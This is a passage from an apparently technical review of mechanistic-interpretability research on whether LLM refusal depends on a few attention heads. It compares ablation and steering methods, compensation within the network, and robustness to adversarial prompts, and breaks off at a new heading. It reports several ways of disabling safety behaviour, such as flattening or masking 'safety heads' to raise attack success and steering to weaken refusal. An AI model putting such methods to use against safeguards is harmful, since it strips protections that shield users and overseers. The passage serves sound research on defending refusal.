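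Either-or heads early in the model are the hardest case, because they have no direct effect and removing just one has no total effect, so neither would enter the starting set. Denoising would find them, provided the second prompt switches both off. Another option is to remove random groups of heads, as Kramár and colleagues do to check for components that attribution patching missed. If each head has a 10 percent chance of being removed, the groups that include A lose the behaviour 10 percent of the time and the groups without A never do. That gives A a score of 0.1 instead of 0, although in a real model, distinguishing such a small difference from noise could take a great many runs.

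## Whether refusal depends on a few heads

Researchers can check a ranking of heads for name copying against a known circuit, but they have no known circuit for refusal. Experiments have also given conflicting results on whether interfering with a few heads weakens refusal at all.

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) altered one attention head for each harmful request, choosing the head whose alteration changed the model's prediction the most. This raised the average attack success rate from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 0.27 to 0.55 in Vicuna. Both chat models are now old, and they share a base model.

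Two experiments from 2026 found that removing heads had almost no effect on refusal. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) removed up to 20 top-ranked heads from each of three other models, and at most one refusal per model turned into an answer. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026), removing any single head of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B left its refusal rate unchanged.

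Small samples don't explain the conflict. Srivastava and Panda's smallest test had 39 refusals, and one change in 39 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13 percent. That is consistent with a modest effect but not with a rise of 60 percentage points. The experiments used different interventions on the heads, ranking methods, models and definitions of a harmful answer.

### Altering a head and deleting it

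Zhou and colleagues' main edit makes a head attend equally to all the tokens so far. The head still writes to the residual stream, but it no longer picks out the words that matter.

Suppose a request has ten tokens, and a head puts 90 percent of its attention on the one dangerous word. Information from that word adds 2 to a refusal score, while information from any other word subtracts 0.5. The head normally contributes 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.75. Deleting its output brings the contribution to 0. Flattening its attention to 10 percent per token brings it to 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.25, so the head now slightly lowers the refusal score. Li and Janson call this kind of effect spoofing. Later layers might also respond differently to the two edits, since a backup that activates when a signal is missing could fail to activate when the signal is present but wrong.

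Zhou and colleagues compared flattening with shrinking a head's output almost to zero, which nearly deletes it. The table shows the rise in attack success on two standard sets of harmful requests, averaged over edits to between one and five heads.

| Model and choice of heads | Requests | Attention flattened | Output shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, same heads for all requests | MaliciousInstruct | +0.68 | +0.02 |
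| | JailbreakBench | +0.63 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2, heads chosen per request | MaliciousInstruct | +0.46 | +0.22 |
| | JailbreakBench | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| Vicuna, same heads for all requests | MaliciousInstruct | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| | JailbreakBench | +0.33 | +0.08 |
| Vicuna, heads chosen per request | MaliciousInstruct | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| | JailbreakBench | +0.33 | +0.10 |

The top two rows fit the idea that a misleading signal does far more harm than a missing one, but the other rows fit it less well. Shrinking heads chosen for each request weakened Llama-2 considerably, and on one set of requests shrinking harmed Vicuna slightly more than flattening did. The comparison also appears to change both the edit and the heads, because the ten highest-scoring heads under flattening barely overlap with the ten highest under shrinking. A clean test would flatten and delete the same heads.

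Other researchers have weakened refusal just by deleting heads. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) ranks heads by how much they write along the refusal direction. Masking a small number of the top heads bypassed the models' safeguards, and the paper proposes training that spreads safety over more heads. *Spot Risks Before Speaking!* (2025) reports a similar result for models that take both images and text. Zeroing the 32 heads that best separated unsafe inputs from safe ones made the models refuse less, though zeroing 64 severely damaged their general abilities.

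The type of edit probably explains part of the conflict, but deleting heads isn't harmless in general. The choice of what replaces a head's output can also hide real differences between heads. In early tests on reasoning models, *Thinking Sparks!* found that practical forms of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

### Different rankings and different models

Srivastava and Panda ranked heads by how strongly they attend to the system prompt, which doesn't measure causal effect. In Llama-3-8B, nine of the top 20 heads were in the first layer, where a head receives only separate words and can't yet detect whether the whole request is harmful. These heads may matter little for refusal. Deleting 20 random heads changed no refusals either, so the experiment gives no evidence that the top-ranked heads matter more for refusal than random ones.

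Kwon's test avoids this problem by covering every head, but because it covers each one on its own, it would miss heads that can substitute for one another. The other null result covers only groups of heads chosen by a weak criterion. Neither result shows what would happen if someone removed a group with large measured effects.

In Llama-2, one fixed head mattered for most requests, so Zhou and colleagues' result there doesn't depend only on picking a new head for each request, which tends to find a large effect because it takes the largest of 1,024. They also ranked heads over a whole set of requests at once. To do this, they collected the model's final-layer activations on the set, extracted the main directions in which those activations vary, and measured how far altering each head rotated these directions. Flattening the top-ranked head raised Llama-2's attack success by 0.63 on one set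 and 0.58 on the other.

The ranking still depends on the prompts. *ASGuard* (2025) repeated the same search and compared its results with heads found by tracing how a model handles one rewording of harmful requests. The search often found heads that are active on harmful requests in general, and less often found those that matter only for that rewording. A list of "safety heads" is better understood as a measurement on a set of prompts than as a fixed part of the model.

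The models may also differ in where refusal happens. Llama-2 and Vicuna share many of their top heads, probably because they share a base model, so they are closer to one case than two. Neither null study tested either model, so the model and the method changed together. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) links the type of refusal circuit to a model's post-training, and calls a circuit MLP-dominant when its important parts are MLP layers instead of heads.

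The studies also differ in their use of system prompts. Zhou and colleagues mostly left the system prompt out to measure the safeguards in the weights rather than those that come from instructions. With Llama-2's official template and system prompt, attack success rose from 0 to a little over 0.3 after the alteration. Srivastava and Panda's models had a system prompt, which may have kept some refusals in place.

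### A changed prediction is not yet a harmful answer

For a single request, Zhou and colleagues' score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. With p for a token's probability before the edit and p′ for its probability afterwards,

score = sum over tokens of p × ln(p / p′).

The score doesn't record the direction of the change. Suppose a model starts its reply with "Sorry" 90 percent of the time, "Sure" 5 percent of the time and a meaningless word 5 percent of the time. One edit changes these to 45, 50 and 5 percent, and another to 45, 5 and 50 percent. Both edits score 0.51, although the first makes the model comply and the second makes it produce nonsense. Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals are so uniform that any departure from them suggests compliance. This is a reasonable basis for shortlisting heads, but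 the shortlist needs to be checked against full replies.

They did generate replies, and scored them by keyword. A reply counted as harmful if it contained none of about forty phrases and was neither very short nor repetitive. The phrases include "However" and "illegal", so a dangerous answer with a warning would count as a refusal. Fluent but irrelevant text could also count as a successful attack. It is hard to say which error is larger.

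Attack success typically peaked at around three altered heads, then fell as the models began to produce nonsense. Kwon found that heavier removal eliminated refusal phrases only by reducing the replies to gibberish. An edit that breaks the model can therefore look harmless if a test counts dangerous answers, or dangerous if it counts refusal phrases.

Damage to the model is unlikely to explain the whole effect in Llama-2. Zhou and colleagues inspected outputs by hand, and the altered model lost little on ordinary reasoning and reading tests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, a separate model trained to recognise harmful content classified the replies, which is better evidence than the absence of refusal keywords.

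### Heads or MLP layers

Zhou and colleagues also put the base model's attention weights into the chat version of Llama-2 and left everything else unchanged. The hybrid was almost as safe as the original chat model. Most of what safety training added must therefore lie outside the attention weights, even though flattening a single head could make the model comply. These findings are compatible if heads gather information about the request, as they learned to do in pretraining, and later MLP layers turn that information into a refusal.

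Newer work mostly supports this division of labour. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) compares each component's output with the refusal direction. MLP layers wrote towards refusal on both harmful and harmless requests, while several heads did so mainly on harmful ones. A head can therefore determine whether the model refuses without supplying most of the signal. If the MLP layers always contribute 3, one head adds 1 on harmful requests, and the model refuses at 3.5, the head triggers refusal while supplying only a quarter of the total. Any score that subtracts contributions on harmless requests from those on harmful ones would attribute the refusal entirely to the head.

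But MLP layers seem to do more than supply a constant push. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), replacing an MLP layer's output on a harmless request with its output on a harmful one generally increased the final evidence of refusal, and the reverse swap reduced it. The effect was clearest in later layers and also appeared when models reasoned before answering. Both results can be right, because the first compares only directions, and an MLP layer could write in the same direction on every request but more strongly on harmful ones.

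Refusal also looks spread out when researchers measure every component's share. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found that in OLMo-3, an open model, the top ten heads accounted for 45 percent of the heads' measured contribution, and that it took 67 heads to account for 80 percent. MLP layers supplied 38 percent of the signal written at the point where the model decides. Editing ten heads in that model would leave most of the signal in place.

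Studies of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, give a mixed picture:

- Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found refusal heads in Qwen3-4B, mostly in its lower layers. Removing them lowered the score of a probe, a simple test that reads refusal from the model's internal state, by more than removing random heads did. Zeroing safety-critical MLP neurons in several models raised the rate of harmful replies by about 13 points, whereas zeroing random neurons lowered it by 2. But it also cut maths accuracy by 18 points, compared with 7 for random neurons, so these neurons don't serve safety alone.
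- Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, looked at models that appear ready to refuse while thinking but lose the signal just before they answer. A small group of deeper heads wrote against refusal at that point. Deleting about 3 percent of the heads brought attack success below 10 percent.

Yin and colleagues chose the heads by their direct contribution to a probe, so their result shows that direct effects can identify heads worth editing and that later layers don't always undo the edit. It doesn't show that refusal comes from a few heads, since the deleted heads were opposing it. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because a classifier trained to detect harmful content will label nonsense as safe. In their tests on full replies, Yin and colleagues limited deletion to 3 percent of heads because removing more could make the text incoherent. They name self-repair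 as a limit on deletion and say they left MLP layers largely unexplored.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusing a dangerous request with declining a question the model can't answer. In all the models they tested, the two kinds of refusal had much of their direction in common, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Removing the five heads that wrote most along the shared direction weakened the shared signal more than removing random heads did. Those heads were mostly near the end of the network in the Llama and Qwen models tested, but spread over early and middle layers in Gemma. Late MLP layers mattered most for the part of the signal specific to unanswerable questions. The removal experiments measured only internal signals, so they don't show whether the models would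 have refused less.

Together, these studies make it unlikely that a few heads contain refusal, though a few may supply information that refusal depends on. The balance between heads and MLP layers could still be partly an artefact of the search. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* uses attribution patching to choose five heads for exact tests, but this method can give near-zero scores to heads that compensate for one another. A circuit might therefore look MLP-dominant because its heads are redundant.

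### Redundancy or compensation

Srivastava and Panda attribute their null result to compensation, but a count of refusals can't establish that. A model can also keep refusing if the deleted heads were irrelevant, or if other components were already supplying enough of a refusal signal. The latter case is redundancy, in which no component has to take over for the deleted heads.

Suppose a model refuses whenever its total refusal signal is at least 4, and the total is 8 before an edit.

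| | Signal from the removed heads | Other components before | Other components after | Total after | Total if the others had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant heads | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Redundancy | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Compensation | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The refusal rate stays at 100 percent. Even the total after the edit is the same for redundancy and compensation, which differ only in the last column. To measure the value in that column, a researcher would repeat the removal with the other components frozen, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads, and check whether the model still refuses.

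The test should first measure a continuous quantity, such as the gap between the logits of a typical refusal opening and a typical compliant one, and then full replies. It also has to freeze only the components suspected of substituting for the head, because if a head has no direct effect, freezing everything after it would guarantee no change, whether or not the head matters.

Removing larger groups of heads doesn't settle the question, because the behaviour can break down in either case once enough of the heads supporting it are gone. Conditional co-ablation has the same limit. In the either-or example, it gives the second head a high score because the result depends on that head once the first is gone, even though the second head never changes its output. If freezing reveals a response, varying the strength of the edit, as Ahmad and colleagues did, can help show whether the response comes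 from a counterweight or a dormant backup.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* describes a version of the freezing test for refusal. The test replaces the attention output in a chosen set of layers with output from another prompt, then either lets the rest of the model respond to the change or restores the original MLP outputs in a second set of layers. The MLP layers in that second set are compensating if the refusal signal changes less when they can respond than when their outputs are restored, and passing the edit on if it changes more.

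*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) provides some evidence about how later heads respond when earlier ones are changed. It separates heads that detect harmful content from later heads that write the refusal signal, and swaps the detection heads' output between harmful and neutral prompts. In five of six models, the refusal heads' contribution shifted in the direction of the swap. Using the neutral signal on a harmful prompt removed 20 to 35 percent of the usual difference in their contribution between harmful and neutral prompts, and using the harmful signal on a neutral prompt produced 39 to 71 percent of that difference.

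The refusal heads weakened when they lost the detection signal, so at this step they were passing on the edit's effect, not compensating for it. Most of their contribution survived, which suggests that they also get the same information from other sources. The difference between the two swaps fits this reading, since adding a signal has a large effect when no other source is active, and removing it has a smaller effect when others remain. This looks more like redundancy than compensation, but the experiment measured the refusal heads' output and not the replies, so later MLP layers could still have compensated for some of the loss.

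Redundancy and compensation can both protect a safeguard from deletion. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) notes that a model that compensates more strongly would keep more of its refusal after the same edit, though it doesn't measure this. It also cites work in which developers randomly deleted part of the refusal signal during fine-tuning, which taught the model to rebuild it and cut attack success by about 95 percent. The difference matters to a defender because under redundancy each deleted head uses up some of the reserve, so the remaining margin roughly indicates how much more damage the model can take, whereas under compensation the margin can stay nearly constant until the backup fails too.

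## Whether steering selected heads can strengthen safe behaviour

Engineers who want a safer model usually want to strengthen a behaviour. Deletion experiments provide little evidence about this, because backup components and components that oppose a signal may respond differently when the signal grows. Head steering tests it directly by adding a vector to the outputs of selected heads while the model writes its reply. Steering can change behaviour a great deal, but it is less clear how much of the change depends on picking the right heads.

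### The standard recipe

Most head steering follows inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li, Patel and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make Llama models answer more truthfully. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, divide the recipe into three steps:

1. Score the heads. The engineer collects questions with good and bad answers, runs the model on each pair, and records every head's output at the last token. For each head, a simple classifier called a linear probe learns to tell good answers from bad ones using that output alone. The heads whose probes are most accurate on held-out pairs, often a few dozen, go on to the next step.
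2. Compute a vector for each selected head. This is v = (mean output on good answers) − (mean output on bad answers).
3. Add the vector during generation. At each token, the head's output h becomes h + εv, where ε sets the strength.

Suppose a head's output has two dimensions and averages (3, 1) on truthful answers and (1, 2) on false ones. The difference, v, is (2, −1). With a strength of 1.5, an output of (1, 1) becomes (4, −0.5). ITI adds 1.5v before the head's last matrix multiplication, so the edit has the same effect as adding 1.5v times that matrix directly to the residual stream.

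A probe's accuracy shows that a head's output contains information about the property, but it doesn't measure the head's direct or total effect. Later layers may not use that information, and the head may be reading it from the residual stream without adding anything new.

### Choosing heads by what they detect or what they write

*Locus* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of words to select heads instead. To reduce toxicity, for example, the method (LocUS) takes the unembedding vectors of words such as "stupid" and "hate" and measures how much of each head's output a combination of those vectors can reproduce. It keeps the heads that score more than two standard deviations above the average. In the main experiments, this left 32 to 49 of roughly 1,000 heads.

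This is close to a direct-effect score, because it compares the head's output with the vectors that produce the logits and ignores everything in between. Like direct logit attribution, it can't predict compensation. It also ignores the size and sign of the head's effect, so a head that has a very small output, or that makes "stupid" less likely, can score as high as one that strongly promotes the word.

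LocUS beat ITI in eight of nine tests, which covered toxicity, sentiment and sycophancy in three models. The exception was sycophancy in Llama, where no method made much difference. In Mistral-7B, the share of toxic replies fell from 23.7 percent to 10.2 percent with ITI and to 2.0 percent with LocUS. ITI made replies more toxic in the other two models, slightly in one and considerably in the other.

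Tallini and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that many heads detect a property but only a few write it strongly. That is plausible, but the methods differ in more than their choice of heads. LocUS also restricts each steering vector to the directions of the chosen words. Without that restriction, its heads still did better than ITI's in seven of the nine tests. LocUS also seems to have steered more strongly. In the sentiment test on Mistral, it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 6.8 to 11.6, while ITI at its published strengths left it at 6.8. Weak steering may therefore explain some of ITI's disadvantage.

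Zhan and colleagues still ranked heads by detection, but they replaced ITI's linear probe with a small neural network that can pick up more complicated patterns, and they steered higher-scoring heads more strongly. Truthfulness improved by an average of 20 percent relative to ITI. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top 48 heads under the two methods hardly overlapped. So besides detection being the wrong thing to measure, part of ITI's problem may be that linear probes detect poorly.

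Neither study tested refusal. Tallini and colleagues acknowledge that LocUS only works when a property shows up in particular words. Refusals tend to use stock phrases, so LocUS might find the heads that produce "sorry", but it would probably miss heads that detect a dangerous request earlier on.

### When accurate probes bring no useful gain

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, applied an ITI-style method to questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They ranked heads by probe accuracy and used validation data to choose the layer, the number of heads and the steering strength. They kept a model only if steering produced an average gain on that data, which it did in three of four models. In the fourth, steering the heads with the most accurate probes produced no average gain, even at the settings that performed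 best on the validation data.

The gains in the other three models were also less meaningful than they looked. The answers were lettered A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. Gao and colleagues kept the steering fixed and changed which letter stood for which answer. If steering towards "expected" had strengthened that judgement, it should have favoured the new letter for "expected". Instead, it mostly still favoured C.

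They measured this in more detail for steering that adds a vector to the whole residual stream. With the original lettering, steering shifted the score by 4.63 towards the intended answer. When A, B and C stood for normal, expected and taboo, it shifted the score by 3.07 towards the original letter and by 0.97 away from the intended meaning. On a different set of moral judgements, however, steering followed the meaning.

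A probe for refusal could fail in the same way. If every refusal in the training data starts with "I'm sorry", the best probes may belong to heads that encode apologies, and steering those heads might add an apology to a harmful answer.

### Choosing heads by their effect on the reply

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, measure what a head does to a whole reply. They take a harmless prompt, such as a request for instructions to plant a flower, and a matching harmful one about planting a bomb, and record the model's reply to each. They then run the harmless prompt with one head's output copied from the harmful run. The score is

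log probability of the refusal − log probability of the helpful reply,

both measured after the swap. A head scores highly if its output on the harmful prompt makes the model more inclined to refuse the harmless one.

They call this an indirect effect because it is the part of the prompt's influence that passes through the head. As with any activation patching, it is also the head's total effect, so the score already includes compensation, at least when only one head is swapped at a time.

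One study compared five ways of choosing heads on refusal, sycophancy and writing in verse, using three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. Steering counted as a success only if a judge model gave the reply top marks for showing the behaviour, staying relevant and being fluent. Averaged over all settings, the success rate was 40 percent both for heads chosen by swapping and for those chosen by attribution patching, a fast approximation of swapping. It was 34 percent for heads chosen by probes, 27 percent for random heads and 26 percent for heads chosen by zeroing.

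Selecting heads by zeroing them did no better than chance, probably because zeroing tests the effect of removing a head's signal, while steering adds one. The test zeroes heads on a harmless prompt, where there is little refusal signal to remove. It can also miss a head that would be a good place to add a signal, if the model compensates for that head's loss. Swapping in a head's output from a harmful prompt is much closer to steering.

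These averages include many settings that were far too weak or too strong, so methods that work over a wide range of settings score higher. The table instead shows the best success rate across ten strengths for refusal in Qwen1.5-14B.

| Share of heads steered | Swapping | Attribution patching | Zeroing | Probes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 80% | 40% | 18% | 18% | 44% |
| 5% | 90% | 80% | 30% | 56% | 68% |
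| 10% | 88% | 88% | 90% | 34% | 94% |
| All | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

The choice of heads matters a lot when steering 3 percent of them. At 10 percent, random heads did as well as any, although they needed a vector eight times its normal size. Steering every head worked just as well with the vector at its normal size. Each figure comes from 50 prompts and is the best of ten attempts, so small differences mean little. In OLMo, another of the three models, probes did slightly better on refusal than swapping did, on average, with the same type of steering vector.

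Steering randomly chosen heads can work because each head gets its own vector, computed from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. If many heads carry some of that difference, amplifying enough of them produces a strong signal. This fits the evidence that refusal is spread over many components. It also makes the exact ranking of heads less important when an engineer can steer many of them.

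The experiment made models refuse harmless requests, which shows control over refusal but doesn't improve safety. The steering vector is the same for every request, so the rest of the model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal reaches 4. A harmful request that it currently answers scores 3, and an ordinary harmless one scores 0. If steering adds 2, the model refuses the harmful request and still answers the harmless one. But it would also refuse a harmless question about medication that already scores 2.5.

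### Releasing an answer and restoring a refusal

Weakening refusal and strengthening it may not be equally easy. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with two options, A and B. One prompt told the model to answer, and the other told it to withhold the answer for safety reasons. The two prompts had the same length, so Liu and colleagues could copy the residual stream from one run into the other at matching positions.

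In Qwen2.5-7B, copying the state at the last token from an answering run into a refusing run made the model give the correct answer every time, though half of the replies still contained refusal wording. The reverse copy never produced a refusal. Depending on the layer, the model gave the correct answer in half of the cases, a third or none, but it didn't say that it was refusing. Restoring refusal took a wider edit:

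| Positions copied from the refusing run, layer 16 | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 50% | 0% |
| Last two tokens | 17% | 66% |
| Last three tokens | 0% | 84% |
| Last four tokens | 100% | 0% |

The last row shows that a larger edit doesn't always have a stronger effect. Copying one more position eliminated the effect, and Liu and colleagues don't have an explanation.

Copying any one of 84 heads over the last three positions did not change the model's behaviour. Replacing layer 16's entire attention output had no effect either, nor did replacing its MLP output. In four other models, the best head tested never restored a refusal, and its largest effect was to lower the rate of correct answers to 83 percent.

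The single-head edits could have failed because one head supplies too little, rather than because later layers compensated by cancelling them. Copying the whole state at layer 16 includes everything that earlier layers added to the stream, while copying a head replaces one small contribution. Single heads also failed to release the answer, so the asymmetry is in how many positions an edit must cover. There is no evidence that releasing an answer takes fewer heads.

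This helps reconcile the result with Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' success. They steered a percentage of all the heads in the model, at every position in the prompt, and restoring refusal seems to need that kind of broad edit. They also used a looser standard for refusal, since their judge looked for more hesitation than before, while Liu and colleagues looked for refusal phrases.

The effect of adding an average direction was similarly lopsided. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding half the average difference between answering and refusing states stopped all correct answers, but refusals reached 84 percent only at twice the full difference. Between those strengths, the model often neither answered correctly nor refused, so a test's result would depend on whether it counted correct answers or refusals. In the 14-billion-parameter version, adding the full difference changed nothing.

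Most of this evidence comes from harmless questions with an instruction to withhold the answer. Liu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with harmful prompts, but only on a selected set where the model's refusals were stable. The asymmetry also depends on the task. When they told Qwen2.5-7B to give the wrong letter instead of refusing, copying a single position worked in both directions.

### Removing the heads that suppress refusal

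Another way to strengthen refusal is to remove whatever opposes it. Yin and colleagues did this in reasoning models that lose their refusal signal just before they answer. The signal is about as strong as in safer models from the same family until the last few tokens of the thinking section, which are the fixed text that closes it.

The tokens in this closing text are nearly identical across replies, so the drop on harmful requests must come from information that heads bring in from earlier tokens. Yin and colleagues therefore scored each head by its direct effect on their refusal probe.

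Two of the models, both trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, originally gave harmful replies to about 32 percent of one set of plain harmful requests, and to 19 and 38 percent of a set written to get around safeguards. Removing 3 percent of the heads brought these rates below 10 percent.

Unlike steering, removing the heads that suppress refusal adds no outside vector, so the engineer doesn't have to choose a strength. But removal can only restore what those heads were subtracting. If they subtract 2 from the refusal signal, removing them adds back only 2. Other suppressing components could also take over from the removed heads.

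Yin and colleagues name self-repair as a limit of their method but didn't measure how much occurred. They also warn that a head involved in suppressing refusal may serve other useful functions. They preferred ordinary safety training on the 700 examples where the refusal signal dropped most, which reduced attack success to between 3 and 6 percent. Training changes the later layers as well as the heads, so it can adapt to compensation that would offset a fixed edit.

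### How a refusal vector travels through later layers

If later layers mostly compensate for steering, stopping them from responding should make the steering stronger. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) reports tests of this kind, in which steering generally became weaker.

Adding a refusal vector to the residual stream made Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them answer harmful ones. The vector was added at least halfway through the network in Gemma and Qwen, and somewhat earlier in Llama. The experiments didn't steer individual heads, but a vector added to a head's output enters the same stream, so later layers should handle it similarly.

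A head can respond to the steering vector by changing its attention weights, which determine the tokens it draws on, or by keeping the same weights and carrying different content from those tokens. To separate these effects, Cheng and colleagues ran each step once without steering, stored the attention weights or the content, and inserted them into the steered run. They also subtracted the steering vector just before it entered the heads' content calculation or the MLP layers. This blocks the component's direct response to the vector but keeps any changes it receives from earlier components.

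| What the steering could no longer change | Average loss of steering performance |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 9% |
| Content carried by heads | 64% |
| Heads' immediate response, through content | 47% |
| MLP layers' immediate response | 45% |

For example, steering made Gemma refuse every harmless request. It still refused 97 percent of them when the attention weights were frozen, but only 43 percent when the content was frozen.

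Later heads and MLP layers therefore produce much of the steering effect. On balance, they pass the refusal signal on and add to it, which is the opposite of compensation, but some individual components could still oppose it. Head 6 of layer 17 in Gemma clearly does this. When the model is steered towards refusal, this head removes harm-related concepts that other heads are adding. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a vector that produces the right concept in some heads may unavoidably produce its opposite in others.

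Attention weights barely affect how a head responds to steering, so the head mostly multiplies the steering vector by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Apart from the effect of normalisation, doubling the vector should then roughly double the head's response, including any opposition to the steering. A backup that stays inactive until some threshold would need a different mechanism, perhaps in the MLP layers, which Cheng and colleagues did not examine closely.

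Changing how the steering vector is computed probably won't avoid the opposing heads. In Gemma and Llama, three methods produced vectors with cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the vectors acted mostly through the same connections. About 10 percent of the connections after the steering layer were enough to recover 85 percent of the effect. The tests covered only small models, each steered at one layer, and an edit spread over many heads and layers could behave differently.

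### Models that correct themselves mid-answer

The recoveries that McKenzie and colleagues studied take place over many tokens and are visible in the text, whereas compensation happens within one forward pass.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. For each of 38 how-to questions, they picked unrelated features and boosted one throughout the reply. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each reply into attempts at each stated restart and scored each attempt out of 100. They set the strength of the boost so that first attempts scored about 30 on average.

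Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 percent of about 4,900 steered replies, and about half of those restarts improved the answer, for an overall recovery rate of 3.8 percent. Without steering, it restarted in none of 7,892 replies. Restarts were most common at strengths slightly below the usual setting. Stronger steering tended to produce repetitive text, so an engineer can't prevent recoveries by raising the strength without damaging the replies.

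To find which of the model's features contribute to restarts, McKenzie and colleagues compared feature activity on correctly matched questions and answers with activity on shuffled pairs. They then set the 26 features that differed to zero during steering. Restarts fell from 7.4 to 5.5 percent of replies, and successful recoveries from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. Zeroing random features of similar activity had no such effect. On 20 new questions, zeroing the 26 features cut recoveries by 30 to 45 percent.

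The features matter, but most restarts happened without them. Around half of the features were more active on off-topic text and half were less active, so they are hard to describe as an error detector. McKenzie and colleagues avoid claiming to have found a monitoring circuit.

To see how much the model's own text helps it stay on topic, they compared three kinds of continuation, all under the same steering, and scored how relevant each was:

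| Text before the continuation | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

The third score is for the corrected text as the model originally wrote it. On-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction may be especially helpful, or the model may be resisting the steering in some other way, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

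The distinction affects how an engineer should test an edit. Checking the logits for the first token of a reply can detect compensation, but it will miss a model that begins with "I'm sorry" and then complies. Checking full replies catches both problems but can't show which one occurred. To separate them, an engineer could compare the edited and unedited models' next-token logits on the same prompt and partial reply, then let each model write its own reply.

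None of these experiments involved refusal or edits to individual heads. In McKenzie and colleagues' work, training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but each restart was no more likely to succeed.

### Steering with feedback

If later layers respond to an edit, one option is to measure the result and correct it. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a PID controller, which many industrial systems use to hold a quantity such as temperature at a target.

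Ordinary steering adds a correction at each layer proportional to the gap between the model's average activation and the average for the desired behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues prove that some gap usually remains if the layers keep disturbing the result. For example, suppose steering removes half of the gap at each layer and the layer then adds 1 back. The gap settles at 2, because removing half of 2 and adding 1 gives 2 again. Steering that removes 80 percent still leaves a gap of 1.25.

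Their method, PID steering, uses three terms:

correction = P × current gap + I × sum of past gaps + D × latest change in the gap.

P, I and D are fixed strengths. The sum of past gaps grows as long as an error remains, until it supplies the missing 1 in the example and the gap closes. This can overshoot, and the last term reduces the overshoot by reacting to how fast the gap is changing. In Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary steering left part of the original error, and using all three terms shrank that remainder to nearly zero. Nguyen and colleagues also report better results than existing methods for reducing toxicity, controlling image style and weakening refusal (jailbreaking).

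This method could deal with predictable compensation. Each layer's correction accounts for how the model responded to earlier corrections, so compensation that always cancels 40 percent of the signal would show up as a remaining gap. However, the method corrects whole layers and would need to be adapted to work on a few selected heads.

The controller helps much less when compensation varies between prompts. It corrects for the average gap over a set of training prompts and doesn't measure the user's prompt, so the edit is too weak on some prompts and too strong on others.

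A controller that measured each prompt separately could adjust for this, but it would still need an error signal that tracks the model's behaviour. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model's internal states moved far enough that it stopped answering, but it did not refuse. A controller could therefore bring its chosen measure to the target without getting the model to produce a usable refusal.

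## Whether head-level fixes hold under adversarial prompts

Engineers usually choose and test an edit on ordinary harmful requests. An attacker can reword a request until the edited head receives very different information, or until unedited components push the model towards answering. The edit can therefore fail on an adversarial prompt even if later layers don't compensate for it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model refuses when its refusal signal reaches 5. On a plain harmful request, one head supplies 2 and the other components supply 2, so the model answers. An engineer then doubles the head's output.

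| Prompt | Head before | Head after | Other components before | Other components after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Attack that disguises the request from the head | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Attack that works through other components | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Attack that triggers compensation | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The edited model refuses the plain request but answers all three attacks, so a count of refusals doesn't distinguish the attacks, even though they need different remedies. To make the model refuse the disguised request, the engineer would have to multiply the head's output by six, which would probably damage the model on other prompts. If an attack works through other components, it may be better to edit those components.

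No published study appears to have measured compensation on adversarial prompts. Yin and colleagues removed refusal-suppressing heads and tested the result on such prompts, but they counted harmful replies instead of measuring compensation. A direct test would apply the same edit to a plain request and to its disguised version, then compare the compensation in the two cases. Without that measurement, existing studies show how often fixes fail under attack but only sometimes show why.

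### What attacks do to the heads behind refusal

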